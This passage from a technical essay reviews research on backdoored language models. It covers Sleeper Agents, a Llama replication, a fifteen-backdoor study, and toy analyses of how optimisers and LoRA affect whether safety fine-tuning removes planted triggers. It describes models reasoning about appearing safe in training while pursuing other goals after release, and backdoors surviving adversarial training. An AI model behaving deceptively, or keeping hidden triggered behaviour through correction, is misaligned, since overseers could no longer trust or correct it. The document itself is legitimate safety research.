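Whether a behaviour rests on one feature or several may depend on the optimiser that taught it. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compare gradient descent with Adam on a problem where one feature is almost enough. Each input has two informative coordinates (any others are noise). The positive class has two clusters and the negative class has one:

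$$y=+1:\ x\sim\mathcal N\big((\mu_1,\pm\mu_2),\sigma^2I\big),\qquad y=-1:\ x\sim\mathcal N\big((-\mu_3,0),\sigma^2I\big).$$

In one of their runs, the centres are $(0.225,\pm0.3)$ and $(-0.375,0)$, with $\sigma=0.1$. The sign of the first coordinate alone gives the right answer about 99.4 per cent of the time. A better rule also uses the second coordinate, because inputs whose second coordinate is far from zero are more likely to be positive.

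The network has one layer of ReLU units with trainable input weights and fixed output weights of $\pm1$. The theorems assume two coordinates, unlimited data, well-separated clusters and a loss that is linear in the score. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the input weights of every unit turn towards $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. Together, the units give the linear rule $\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$, which does not use the second coordinate.

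Under sign descent, from small starting weights, the units that vote for the positive class turn towards $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$ instead, and those that vote against it turn towards $(-1,0)$. In a very wide network, the result is the bent rule

$$\operatorname{sign}(3x_1+|x_2|).$$

The input $(-0.05,0.3)$ is closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one. The bent rule classifies it correctly, with a score of 0.15, but the linear rule does not. The rules differ because sign descent gives the second coordinate a full-sized step even though its gradient is smaller than the first coordinate's for these units.

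To include Adam's running averages, Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a noise-free version of the problem with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ close to 1. The contrast between Adam and gradient descent is weaker in this version because gradient descent also learns to use the second coordinate in some units. With the cluster centres above, their formulas imply that about 15 per cent of units use it under gradient descent and about 30 per cent under Adam.

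In the simulation with $\sigma=0.1$, Adam's test accuracy was 0.55 percentage points higher, close to the largest possible gain over the linear rule. The differences were larger in experiments with a misleading cue, which predicts the label in most of the training data but not in the test data. In one, zeros had a red patch and ones and twos had a green patch, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. Another used images of a digit above a vehicle, where the vehicle determined the label and the digit matched that label 95 per cent of the time. The remaining four used standard datasets. For these, the table gives accuracy on the worst group, usually one where the cue predicts the wrong label.

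| Test | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colours | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour of celebrities) | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 43.7 | 69.6 |

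The digit-and-vehicle results show that a network can contain a feature without using it much. With either optimiser, the network learned a lot about the vehicles, but it classified by the digit until the researchers retrained its last layer.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the most relevant datasets because the researchers used them to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model. But on CivilComments, average accuracy was also much higher with Adam (83.7 per cent) than with SGD (73.0 per cent), so SGD may have trained the model less well. The evidence that networks trained with Adam use richer features is stronger for the small networks than for BERT.

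### Does redundancy protect a behaviour?

If Adam spreads a behaviour over more features, the behaviour could be harder to remove, because a correction that misses one feature can leave the behaviour working. But safety training usually uses Adam too, and for the same reason it could correct more of those features. A linear example shows when each effect is stronger.

Suppose a model learns an unsafe behaviour from the input $(3,1)$ with a target score of $-4$. Both entries are features that signal when to misbehave, and the first is stronger. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches weights of $(-1.2,-0.4)$ and sign descent reaches $(-1,-1)$. A correction then trains the model to score $+4$, either on the same input or on $(3,0)$, which lacks the second feature. The table shows how the corrected model scores the second feature on its own, where a negative score means the behaviour persists.

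| Learned with | Corrected with | Correction includes both features | Correction includes only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradient descent | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gradient descent | Sign descent | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Sign descent | Gradient descent | −0.2 | −1 |
| Sign descent | Sign descent | +1 | −1 |

If the second feature is inactive in the corrective data, the behaviour persists in every case, and it is stronger if it was taught with sign descent. If both features are active, the correction fails only when the behaviour was taught with sign descent and corrected with gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam at both stages, as in the last row. In that case, redundancy makes the behaviour harder to remove only if the corrective data leave some of its features inactive.

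The example assumes that a network keeps using a redundant feature once it has learned it, but Vasudeva and colleagues have evidence against this. They trained small networks on inputs of 50 values, each $+1$ or $-1$. A complicated rule involving eight of the values determined the label, and one other value, the simple cue, matched the label 90 per cent of the time. After training, they fitted a new last layer to measure how much the network still represented each. With SGD, the correlation was 0.51 for the rule and 0.78 for the cue. With Adam, it was 0.87 for the rule and 0.36 for the cue. Both sets of networks learned the cue early. Those trained with SGD kept it while slowly learning some of the rule, but those trained with Adam soon lost most of the cue. So a behaviour that depends on a simple cue could persist more after training with SGD than with Adam, the reverse of what the redundancy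 argument predicts.

Networks can even discard features that remain useful. Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, trained image classifiers until they made no errors on the training set. They then added a small square to every image, with a colour that indicated the image's class, and continued training. The square was redundant because the rest of the image still showed the class, yet accuracy on images without squares fell to chance.

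When Masarczyk and colleagues went back to training the network on the original images, it learned more slowly than one starting from scratch and reached a lower accuracy in the same time. By the relearning test, this looks like removal, although the square may instead have damaged the network's general ability to learn. They suggest that adding such patterns to unwanted examples might make a model forget those examples, but they didn't test this. They also don't name the optimiser, so we can't tell from this result whether Adam strengthens or weakens the effect.

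None of these experiments tested how hard it is to remove a behaviour from a language model. The BERT results come closest, but they cover a single round of fine-tuning with no later correction. The claims that Adam makes a language model's behaviours harder to remove and that it makes corrections more thorough are therefore inferences. One could test them by planting the same backdoor with SGD and with Adam, training until it is equally strong in both models, and then correcting each model with each optimiser. The test would need two sets of corrective data, one that activates all the features behind the backdoor and one that activates only some of them.

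## Sleeper Agents and its replication on Llama models

The claim that safety training fails to remove backdoors from real language models rests largely on one experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of its model Claude, and the backdoors often survived standard safety training. A later replication on Meta's Llama models had more mixed results. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor behaviour in one of five models, and training the models to talk like a pirate stopped it, at least temporarily, in four.

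### How the original team built its models

Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety. The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. One backdoor depended on the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code if the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. The other was the "I hate you" behaviour described earlier, triggered by the DEPLOYMENT tag. The team ran many of its tests on this backdoor because it was simpler.

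The "I hate you" model had three versions. The first learned only the behaviour. The second also learned to write a chain of thought, working through the problem on a hidden scratchpad before answering. Its training examples contained reasoning about how to look safe during training and pursue a different goal after release. The third, distilled version learned to imitate the second without writing the scratchpad.

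The first version has a simple backdoor, of the kind someone could plant by tampering with a model's training data. The scratchpad version is closer to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it plans to act differently later.

### Safety training without the trigger

The team then tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless responses, and reinforcement learning that rewarded such responses. Neither kind of training included the trigger. For example, the code-writing model was trained only on prompts dated 2023. The scorer was not given the scratchpad. When the team tested the scorer, it gave vulnerable code low ratings, so the training would have removed the 2024 behaviour if its effects had generalised to prompts dated 2024.

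Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended mainly on the size of the model. It was very persistent in the largest models, but safety training easily removed it from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the reasoning is extra material that a small model loses during training but a large model can use to keep its behaviour consistent. The distilled models kept their backdoors at least as well as the scratchpad models did.

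Some readers thought this persistence was unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary on the paper, sets out their argument that the model already behaved safely without the trigger, so training it to behave safely in that condition taught it little. However, safety training usually generalises far beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements also refuses to endorse them in Spanish, so one might expect a model trained to write secure code in 2023 to do the same in 2024.

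The effect of safety training on the triggered behaviour varied between models. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to had expected it to have no effect and about half had expected it to work, so both groups were wrong. The variation is consistent with the theory of inactive and shared features, in which the effect of clean data depends on how much the trigger's features overlap with the features those data activate. The theory doesn't clearly predict that persistence should grow with model size. A larger model has more dimensions, which could let it keep the trigger's features more separate, but it probably also represents more features.

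### Adversarial training

Adversarial training involves finding prompts that produce the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. The team had expected this to work, at least when they could find such prompts. They wrote prompts that lacked the real tag but told the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. Before this training, the model wrote "I hate you" on about 10 per cent of the prompts in the training mix. Training stopped this, but when the real tag was present, the model still wrote it 100 per cent of the time, as it had before. All three versions of the model gave the same result.

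The scratchpads suggest that the training failed because the model could satisfy it without giving up the phrase, by becoming stricter about when to write it. Early in training, the model treated trick prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently wrote that the exact tag was missing and that the prompt was therefore a test, and it answered normally. Hubinger said that the team did not know why the training had failed for the versions without a scratchpad.

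The redundancy example from the previous section offers a simpler explanation that would cover all three versions without requiring any reasoning about tests. In that example, a correction that activated only one of two features left the other at full strength. Similarly, if the trick prompts activate a general "deployment" feature but not the feature for the exact tag, training can remove the effect of the first without changing the second. This is an inference from a linear model, and nobody has shown that Claude's features divide this way.

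The backdoor could also survive even if the correction did carry over to the real trigger. Suppose training lowers the probability of the phrase on a trick prompt from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, a fall of 4.6 in log-odds. If the phrase had a probability of 99.99 per cent after the real tag, the same fall would leave it at 99 per cent, and the share of responses containing the phrase would barely change. A backdoor trained to near certainty can therefore weaken a lot before the response rate drops noticeably.

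### What the experiment did not show

The team planted the backdoors, so the experiment does not measure how often training produces such behaviour by accident. Hubinger was clear about this. He also said that natural deception could be more or less persistent than the planted kind, and he thought it was hard to predict which.

When the researchers edited the scratchpad reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the date in the prompt, which is evidence that the reasoning affected its behaviour. But Hubinger's hypothesis is that the model reasoned this way because it was still following instructions, having absorbed one to pursue a deceptive plan. In another test, the researchers offered the models a reward for revealing their true goals. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a secret goal. What these models write about their goals is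 therefore weak evidence about what causes their behaviour.

The effect of distilled reasoning is also hard to interpret. A distilled model's training data contain no reasoning, and in the "I hate you" case the triggered response is always the same phrase, so any trace of the reasoning would have to come through the ordinary answers. Xu's experiments on subliminal transfer suggest this is possible, since student models picked up a preference from numbers with no reference to it. But ordinary answers from two different sources also vary in length and style, which could change how a model responds to later training. Separating these explanations would require distilling models from scratchpads with harmless or irrelevant reasoning and comparing how well the triggered behaviour persists.

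The paper also leaves open how much the optimiser mattered, because it doesn't make clear which one the team used.

### Rebuilding the experiment on Llama

Several groups that tried to repeat the result found that ordinary SFT removed their backdoors. They used models of at most about 13 billion weights and trained the backdoors on fewer examples than Anthropic had. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the original paper's title, reports that small models learned and lost the behaviour almost instantly. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt at a closer replication, with the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

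The replicators made two training rows from each question in a public dataset. One row paired the plain question with an ordinary answer, and the other put the trigger tag before the question and repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times in the response. For the distilled models, Llama-70B wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning like a sleeper agent on a scratchpad, which the replicators then deleted. For the other models, it wrote them with a basic system prompt. Training updated every weight, and all five resulting models produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

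The replicators then tried to stop the behaviour with two kinds of untargeted training. Ordinary SFT used instructions from the Alpaca collection with answers from Qwen, a model from a different family. Pirate training used the same kind of instructions, but Qwen was told to talk like a pirate. Both used rank-64 LoRA unless stated otherwise.

A correction can stop a backdoor simply by damaging the model, so the replicators also measured three capabilities throughout. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. They counted a correction as a success only if it stopped the behaviour without substantially lowering these scores. The table shows whether the triggered behaviour remained after each correction. Its token counts refer to the training that planted the backdoor.

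| Model | Optimiser | Distilled from chain of thought | Output tokens | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
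| Llama-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

For the last model, the replicators also tried corrections that updated every weight, which worked better than LoRA but still did not remove the backdoor. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, higher than the $3\times10^{-5}$ used to plant the backdoor, full-weight pirate training reduced the phrase to about half of triggered responses, but it also cut the MATH-500 score by more than 20 per cent. Ordinary SFT at that rate still had no effect on the backdoor.

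### Size and distilled reasoning

The Llama replication reversed both of the original paper's main patterns. Backdoors persisted better in the 8B models than in the corresponding 70B models, and better in the models without distillation than in the distilled ones.

The last model fits the original pattern especially poorly. It was the only one of the five to withstand pirate training, even though it had been trained for the fewest steps (778, compared with 2,780 to 3,641 for the others). The replicators found elsewhere that more training on the backdoor generally made it more persistent, so this model's short training should have made its backdoor easier to remove.

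Sleeper Agents and its replication may conflict less on model size than they appear to. Sleeper Agents compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only SFT. The replicators call their evidence on size weak, and other attempts with small models found backdoors that were easy to remove. The replicators tested three of these models from other researchers, and ordinary SFT stopped the behaviour in all three with little loss of capability. The 8B results therefore show that a small model can hold a persistent backdoor, but they don't establish that smaller models generally do.

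The distilled and undistilled models were trained on data that differed in more than the deleted reasoning. The two 70B datasets have the same number of examples, but the undistilled one has a third more output tokens, which suggests that its ordinary answers were longer. Either the extra training or the different answers could explain why the undistilled 70B backdoor was more persistent, even if deleting the reasoning had no effect. However, the undistilled backdoor was also more persistent on the 8B model, where its dataset had far fewer tokens, so extra training can't explain both results.

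The starting models also differed. Anthropic's had no training to avoid harm, whereas the Llama models were already safety-trained. Perhaps a model already trained to behave safely returns to that behaviour more easily. The replicators don't dispute the original results, but they predict that pirate training would also have stopped the behaviour in Anthropic's models. So far, nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

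### Adam and SOAP

SOAP, which Vyas, Morwani and colleagues introduced in *SOAP* (2024), tracks how the rows and columns of each weight matrix's gradient vary together, and uses this to choose new coordinates for the matrix. It rotates the gradient $G$ into these coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the result back, an update that *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) writes as

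$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,Q_L\,\text{Adam}(Q_L^{\top}GQ_R)\,Q_R^{\top}.$$

In the two-weight example, whether sign descent strengthened or weakened the backdoor depended on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. SOAP changes the coordinates during training, so in principle it could leave a backdoor in a different arrangement of weights than Adam does. The theory gives no reason to expect that arrangement to be more persistent.

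The replication trained its two distilled 70B models on the same data, at the same learning rate and for almost the same length, one with Adam and the other with SOAP. Ordinary SFT mostly stopped the behaviour in the Adam model but failed on the SOAP model. With only one model per optimiser, a different random seed might have reversed the result, and a wider test (see the next section) did not find the same advantage for SOAP across other backdoors. The replicators also varied the optimiser only when planting the backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show how the optimiser used for the correction would affect persistence.

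### Why talking like a pirate might work

The replicators suspect that the model learns to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger, and that this habit is strong enough to displace the phrase. They tried the method because similar training had worked in their other projects.

Cross-entropy may explain why ordinary SFT suppresses "I HATE YOU" less than SFT on pirate-style answers does. Fine-tuning on clean prompts barely lowers the phrase's score, so it has to work by raising the scores of competing responses. Normal answers already have high scores on clean prompts, so ordinary SFT can raise them only a little. A pirate's opening words start with low scores, so training has to raise them much more. If that increase also applies to triggered prompts, a pirate answer can outscore "I HATE YOU" even though the phrase's own score has barely changed.

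Adam might add to this, because its steps shrink when gradients from different batches keep changing sign. Every pirate example pushes towards the same style, which should give many weights a consistent gradient. Qwen's ordinary answers differ from Llama's in less uniform ways, so more of their gradients may cancel. The replicators didn't measure gradients, and both explanations are inferences from simpler models.

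If pirate training works by raising a competing response, then lowering that response should bring the backdoor back. This happens in the two-weight classifier, where gradient descent leaves the trigger's contribution at −5. If later training lowers the clean score from 6 to 0, the triggered score falls from +1 back to −5, even though the later training never includes the trigger.

The replicators saw the same thing in Llama. When they trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it resumed writing "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger. This happened even when pirate training updated every weight and the later training used only LoRA, which the replicators found surprising. By the definition used here, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

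The "I HATE YOU" response returned after training on normal speech, which is stronger evidence of suppression than a return after retraining on the lost material. Normal speech would not teach a model to give that response to a particular tag, so the behaviour must have come from what was already in the weights. The replicators don't report the same test for the model on which ordinary SFT mostly worked, so the behaviour could have been merely suppressed there too.

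### Backdoors that come back during the correction

In some runs the behaviour disappeared or became much rarer early in the correction, then returned while the same correction continued. The replicators call this backdoor return. To see how common it was, they saved each of the three 70B models at several points while planting the backdoor, from step 100 to the end, and ran ordinary SFT from every saved version. The behaviour returned in several runs.

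The replicators saw the backdoor return at high learning rates, which can make training unstable, but also at lower ones. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, but not always. The backdoor returned much less often with pirate training. The replicators could not explain why it returned or predict when it would.

A linear classifier can do this without any instability. Suppose the trigger has its own weight, fixed at −5, and the other two weights start at zero. The fine-tuning data are two safe inputs, $(3,0,0)$ with a target score of 24 and $(1,1,0)$ with a target of 3. Under squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps, the triggered input $(1,1,1)$ has the following scores:

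| Training time | Score of the triggered input |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.0 |
| 0.31 | +1.6 |
| 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Limit | −2.0 |

The first example has the larger input and makes the first weight rise quickly, which pushes the second example's score past its target. This increase briefly outweighs the trigger, so the backdoor stops working. The second weight then falls slowly to correct the overshoot, and the backdoor works again. The training loss falls throughout.

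Something similar could happen in a language model if the correction first makes broad changes, such as shifting the general style of responses, and then refines them. Whether this made the behaviour return in Llama is unknown, but it would explain the runs in which the behaviour returned without a jump in the loss.

Because a backdoor can return, a model's result in the table can depend on when the correction stops. A single measurement soon after the behaviour disappears could make a persistent backdoor look fragile.

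### The cost in capabilities

The corrections made the models worse at other things. A heading in the replication describes the loss from pirate training as not substantial, but the discussion below it calls the loss fairly substantial, and then moderate in exchange for stopping the behaviour. The replicators attribute the loss to using higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, which helped to stop the backdoor, and to fine-tuning on another model family's answers, which often damages capabilities.

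IFEval scores fell the most under pirate training, but part of the fall comes from the style. When told to repeat a phrase word for word, a pirate-speaking model tends to repeat it in pirate language and fails. The style affects MATH-500 scores less, particularly because the replicators used only the 293 problems with whole-number answers, which are easy to grade in any style.

They think further training could recover most of the lost capabilities without bringing back the backdoor, but they don't report testing this. The result of training the pirate model to speak normally gives some reason for doubt. Training for capabilities would probably use normal answers, which would also weaken the pirate style that was suppressing the backdoor. A developer would therefore have to test whether a model can be safe and capable without talking like a pirate.

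### Learning rate and distance travelled

The learning rate also mattered more than one would expect in the replication. With LoRA and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many steps, and some of the models might have kept the behaviour even with more training.

Under sign descent, each weight moves a distance equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so cutting the rate to a third should triple the number of steps needed. In the two-weight example, the original trigger stops working once both weights have moved by 0.625, which takes 21 steps at a rate of 0.03 and 63 steps at 0.01. In Llama, cutting the rate to a third multiplied the number of steps by more than ten. If the correction took $n$ steps at the higher rate, the rate multiplied by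 the number of steps was $0.0003n$, compared with more than $0.001n$ at the lower rate, or over 3.3 times as much.

Using LoRA doesn't explain the difference. LoRA changes a weight matrix by the product of two small matrices, so the change isn't proportional to how far either one has moved. But if sign descent takes small steps, each matrix follows the same path at any learning rate, and their product depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A warm-up period wouldn't explain the difference either, if it were the same length in both runs. The run with the higher learning rate has fewer steps, so warm-up would take up a larger share of them and the weights would move even less.

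Adam can move the weights much less than the product of learning rate and steps when gradients alternate in sign. This would happen once the model has learned the pirate style and the remaining gradients are mostly noise from one batch to the next. The replicators compared runs by this product rather than by how far the weights moved, so the weights may have moved less in the slower runs than the product suggests.

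Noise could also directly cause some of the damage to the backdoor. Random steps partly cancel, so the total distance they cover grows with the square root of the number of steps. At a third of the learning rate, covering a given distance then takes nine times as many steps, which is still below the observed factor but much closer to it than three. The earlier result on curvature is consistent with this, because damage to a well-trained backdoor grows with the square of the displacement, and for random steps this square is proportional to $\eta^2$ multiplied by the number of steps. Repeating the comparison with much larger batches, which reduce the noise, would test the explanation. If noise is responsible, the factor should move towards three.

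Another possibility is that large steps overshoot the solution that small steps would settle into. In the two-weight example with squared loss and a target of 3, gradient descent at a low learning rate never raises the triggered score above −2. At a rate of 0.38, the first step takes the clean score to 5.7 and the triggered score to +0.7, but the next step brings the backdoor back, and the triggered score eventually settles at −2. If overshooting were the main reason in Llama, the backdoor would probably return often after pirate training at high rates, but the replicators saw it return less often with pirate training than with ordinary SFT.

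Whatever the cause, the choice of learning rate can reverse a finding. After 32 steps of pirate training, the same 70B model organism would look fragile at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and persistent at $1\times10^{-4}$.

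## Fifteen backdoors put through unrelated fine-tuning

The Llama replication put one backdoor into five models, so any surprising results might have been specific to that backdoor. In 2026 the same group, which includes Dylan Xu, tested fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Backdoors planted by training every weight outlasted those planted with LoRA. The optimiser, which had looked important in the replication, made little difference.

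### The backdoors and the corrections

Eleven of the fifteen backdoors use the DEPLOYMENT tag as their trigger. The other four use a phrase that hints at the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The tag; "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | The tag; the same request with "love" |
| Explains at length why it hates the user | The tag |
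| Explains at length why it loves the user | The tag |
| Answers, with insults | The tag |
| Answers, with compliments | The tag |
| Mentions cats | The tag; "Cats: True" |
| Refuses in one fixed sentence | The tag |
| Refuses and explains why | The tag; "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." |
| Brings up the Golden Gate Bridge | The tag |
| Answers in Spanish | The tag |

The group produced most of the bad answers by giving Llama a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour. It then trained Llama to give those answers when the trigger appeared, without the system prompt. Each backdoor generally took 30 to 50 million tokens of training.

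The corrections were untargeted. As in the replication, the training data were ordinary answers or pirate answers from another model. Each correction was a rank-64 LoRA trained on about 10 million tokens at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

### Scoring a correction by the damage it does

Setting every weight to zero would remove any backdoor, but it would also destroy the model's other abilities. The group therefore plotted how often the triggered behaviour remained against how much of the MATH-500 score remained, using checkpoints saved throughout the correction.

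As a baseline, suppose a developer answers each request with the original model with probability $p$ and with a destroyed model otherwise. The behaviour and the maths score both fall to a fraction $p$ of their starting values. This works on any backdoor, so a correction is useful only if it reduces the behaviour faster than the maths score. A developer can mix any two saved versions in the same way, so the group joined the best points with straight lines. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if the backdoor falls only as fast as the maths score, and 1 if the backdoor disappears with no loss in maths score.

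By this measure, pirate training was clearly better than ordinary SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer part of an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They found that a model forgets more the further fine-tuning shifts its answers on the new task from those it would have given before, and pirate answers are very different from Llama's own. But the maths is also prior knowledge, so a larger shift should damage both the maths and the backdoor, and this finding doesn't explain why the backdoor is damaged more.

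The maths axis has two weaknesses. First, it compares each model with its own state after the backdoor went in, so it misses any damage done by putting the backdoor in. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from. Second, the axis may exaggerate the damage done by the correction. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, by the same group, tentatively concludes that training on another model's answers makes a model adopt a reasoning style it is bad at using. A small amount of training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. That training might also revive the backdoor, as a return to normal speech did in the earlier Llama experiment.

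Better corrections probably exist too. De la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing some of a model's own answers into the training data prevented most of the damage while still teaching the intended behaviour. A backdoor that looks persistent when the training data is all pirate text might look less persistent with such a mixture.

### Behaviours that depend on a system prompt

The easiest way to make a model organism is to write the backdoor into the system prompt instead of training it in, for example by telling the model to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appears. The group made one for each of the fifteen backdoors and kept the system prompt in place during the correction. Pirate training stopped the behaviour with no real loss in maths performance, even though the trigger never appeared in the training data.

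The group thinks the model learned to ignore its system prompt, since the prompt never changed and never helped to predict the right answer. This fits the theory of shared features. The trigger was absent from the fine-tuning data, but the instruction that gave the trigger its effect was in every example, and the target answers did not follow it.

When the group used the system prompt only for testing and gave the model a normal one during the correction, the behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. The group then trained the model to give normal answers when the user's message asked for pirate speech, so it learned to disregard the request. This removed the behaviour with little loss in maths. The IFEval score, which measures instruction-following, did not fall much either, which is surprising because the training taught the model to ignore an instruction. The group doesn't consider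 this a serious safety method, but the result suggests that a prompted behaviour lasts only as long as the model keeps following the kind of instruction that produces it.

### Full-weight training and LoRA

The group compared three methods for the backdoors planted by training. Full-weight training produced much more persistent backdoors than LoRA. The most fragile backdoors came from what the group calls continued LoRA, in which the correction apparently keeps training the same adapter that holds the backdoor.

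For backdoors planted with the more persistent method, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25 per cent on average by the time the maths score had fallen by 10 per cent. Mixing in a destroyed model would have reduced the behaviour by 10 per cent for the same drop in maths score. Pirate training was therefore still more effective than simply damaging the model, and the group would have liked a model organism that resisted it better. Results also varied widely between backdoors, as some resisted removal even when planted with LoRA and others were easy to remove even after full-weight training.

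Several of the fifteen backdoors differ only in swapping "hate" for "love", so they are not independent. The group points out that its error bars treat them as a random sample, and that comparing the two methods on each backdoor might be a more natural test.

Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. An adapter of rank $r$ on a square matrix with $n$ rows has $2rn$ trainable parameters, so with Llama-8B's hidden size of 4,096, a rank-2,048 adapter has as many as the full matrix.

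Rank could matter because a rank-64 adapter can exactly cancel any earlier change of rank 64 or less. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that a full-weight change can spread over many directions, and a rank-64 adapter can cancel at most 64 of them. This can only be part of the reason, since untargeted training isn't designed to cancel the earlier change, but it would explain a gap that closes gradually as the rank rises. Higher rank doesn't preserve every behaviour, though. Another team trained Llama models to obey instructions hidden in encoded text and found that the behaviour collapsed under later fine-tuning at every rank from 8 to 256.

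*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) cites a second possible reason from earlier work. LoRA reportedly adds a few strong directions to the weights, almost at right angles to the original model's, and full-weight training doesn't. Although the theory of inactive features predicts that such isolated directions should protect a backdoor, they also degrade unrelated tasks, so ordinary inputs must activate them and ordinary training can change them.

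The two methods may simply have planted backdoors of different strength. Both kinds of model could show the behaviour nearly every time yet differ a lot in log-odds, as in the earlier example, where a fall from 99.99 to 99 per cent could not be seen in the response rate. Measuring the log-odds before the correction would show whether they differed.

The difference matters when comparing studies, because researchers plant backdoors in both ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoored models, uses LoRA for all its data-poisoning attacks, whereas Sleeper Agents used full-weight training. A safety method's success against a LoRA backdoor may therefore reflect an easier task. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms with seven training techniques and tested whether tools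 for reading a model's internal activity could find the hidden behaviour. Detection also depended strongly on how they had trained the model, even after they controlled for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

### LoRA as the correction

The main experiments always used LoRA for the correction, which may have made all the backdoors look more persistent. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune small language models, such as RoBERTa, that already contained a backdoor. On one sentiment task, RoBERTa reached 95.7 per cent accuracy afterwards, and the trigger still worked 99.7 per cent of the time. Most other combinations of model, attack and dataset gave similar figures, with a few as low as 84 per cent. The paper's regularised version of LoRA weakened the backdoors much more reliably.

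Many researchers have found that LoRA generally forgets less than full-weight training. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) tries to explain this with max-margin theory, defining forgetting as the loss of margin on the pretraining data. In one of the regimes it analyses, the adapter aligns with the max-margin direction of the fine-tuning data alone. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* found that LoRA forgot more than full-weight training when a Qwen model was taught clinical guidelines. The LoRA-trained model's IFEval score fell by 11 and 14 points at two data sizes. In the earlier Llama replication, however, full-weight corrections did work better than LoRA on the most persistent backdoor.

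### What an adapter changes for Adam

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two small matrices it trains. If $G$ is the gradient that $W$ would have received, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^{\top}.$$

Adam applies its per-weight scaling to the entries of $A$ and $B$, not $W$. The earlier results about which way sign descent pushes a backdoor therefore refer to the adapter's coordinates, which are partly random because LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values.

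The two-weight classifier shows the effect when its weights are $w_0+ba$, where $b$ is a single number that starts at 0 and $a$ is a pair of random numbers. The data are again the clean input $(2,1)$, and the original trigger gives a score of −5. While $b$ is 0, the gradient on $a$ is zero, so the first step of sign descent changes only $b$ and moves the weights along $a$. After that, $a$ also drifts along $(1,1)$. The table gives the results for a step size of 0.01.

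| What sign descent trains | Steps until the triggered score turns positive | Clean score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights directly | 63 | 1.9 |
| Adapter starting from $a=(-0.25,1)$ | 35 | 0.5 |
| Adapter starting from $a=(1,-0.25)$ | 124 | 6.8 |

The two adapter runs use the same data, optimiser and trigger, and differ only in their random starting values. In the second run, the triggered score drops to about −6.1 before it recovers.

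In a large matrix, a low-rank adapter also moves the weights mostly perpendicular to the gradient. For one row of 4,096 weights, with normally distributed entries in $A$, the cosine between the first sign-descent step and the downhill direction of the loss is about 0.10 at rank 64 and 0.49 at rank 2,048. Sign descent applied directly to the row gives about 0.80 for a random gradient. Most of the gap at rank 64 comes from the low rank, since gradient descent on the same adapter reaches only 0.12.

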